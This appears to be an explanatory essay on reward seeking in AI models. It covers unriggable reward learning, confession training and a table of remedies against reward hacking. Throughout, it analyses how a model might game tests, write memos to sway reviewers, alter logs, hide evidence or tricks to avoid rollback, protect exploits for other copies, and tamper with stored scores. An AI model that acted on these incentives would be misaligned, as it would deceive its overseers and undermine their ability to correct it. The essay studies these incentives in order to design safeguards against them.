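People sometimes revise a score because they have changed their minds about what they want. *Reward function learning the value function* describes a robot that may turn out to be rewarded for cooking pizzas or for washing away mud splatters. Its reward drops by 1/20 for every turn it is active, whichever job it has. If it can influence which job people choose, it has a reason to steer them towards the one that gives more reward.

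In a 2020 paper on learning a reward function while acting, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues defined two conditions that would prevent this. Let $\rho(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}[\rho(R \mid h)]$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The robot can find out which job it has, but nothing it does can make either job more likely on average.

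A process is uninfluenceable if it only learns about facts that the agent can't change. In symbols,

$$\rho(R \mid h) = \sum_e P(e \mid h)\,\eta(R \mid e),$$

where $e$ is a possible environment and $\eta(R \mid e)$ is the probability that $R$ is the right reward function in that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The reverse is true if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

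A record open to revision can easily fail both conditions. Suppose a company will decide next month whether speed or readability mattered more in a program, and each is equally likely. Fast code will earn 0.9 if the company chooses speed and 0.1 if it chooses readability, so its expected score is 0.5. If the model can write a memo that raises the probability of choosing speed to 90%, the expected score rises by 0.32 to 0.82, even though the code hasn't improved.

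A developer could write down its criteria before the episode and let later reviewers use new evidence but not new criteria. It then couldn't correct a bad criterion for that episode, and the model would still have a reason to hide evidence. Armstrong and colleagues' formula assumes that the process correctly accounts for how the agent's actions affected what it observed, but an engineer reading an altered log may not know that the model altered it.

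### Confessions

Developers can also ask a model what it did. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer. The reward for honesty didn't depend on how well the model had done the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. Other developers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

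For a final-reward seeker, it matters whether an admission can ever lower the main score. Keeping the two rewards separate protects that score when the graders first assign it, but an engineer might read the confession next week and change the score for the code from 1 to −2. Suppose an honest confession earns 1 more than a denial, and the engineer changes the main score after a share $k$ of confessions. If the model denies the trick, she finds it anyway with probability 0.02. A model that cares about both final scores should confess only if

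$$1 > 3(k - 0.02),$$

which means that $k$ must be below about 35%.

An on-episode reward seeker, which cares only about the current episode, would instead confess even if this was certain to lower the score for the code, because the confession is a separate episode with its own reward. If it foresaw the confession while writing the code, it might avoid the trick, or disguise it well enough to mislead itself when it later had to confess.

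Developers usually won't know which kind of model they have. The safer choice is to finalise the main score before asking for a confession but leave the honesty score open to revision. An honest admission then can't reduce the score for the code, and developers can still penalise a false denial discovered a year later. However, a trick that exploited the tests keeps its reward, so training continues to reinforce it until developers fix the tests. A beyond-episode reward seeker might still stay silent so that developers don't fix the tests and other copies can keep using the trick.

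OpenAI's method trains the same weights to give both answers and confessions. *Split Personality Training* warns that this could in theory harm ordinary performance, and instead puts the honest persona in a small add-on that developers switch off while the main model works. Training the persona then can't change the main model's behavior, so it can't make the model worse at its task or stop it from cheating.

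### The incentives that remain

| Remedy | Incentive it removes or weakens | Incentive it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Close the record early | Controlling the score after the deadline | Cheating in ways that reviewers will discover too late |
| Repair the task and retrain from an earlier checkpoint | Using the repaired trick | Hiding other tricks to avoid another rollback |
| Use better-informed evaluators | Deceiving people who know less | Deceiving the best evaluator likely to look |
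| Use MONA with approval that ignores outcomes | Setting up a later reward hack | Single-step hacks and manipulating the overseer |
| Plan with the current reward function | Rewriting the function or, in the second design, resisting its correction | Exploiting mistakes in the current function |
| Fix the criteria in advance | Influencing what later reviewers value | Hiding evidence from them |
| Ask for a confession after closing the main score | Staying silent to protect that score | Using the trick, and protecting it for other copies |
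| Restrict access to stored scores | Tampering that the model can't carry out | Finding a way around the security or influencing someone with access |
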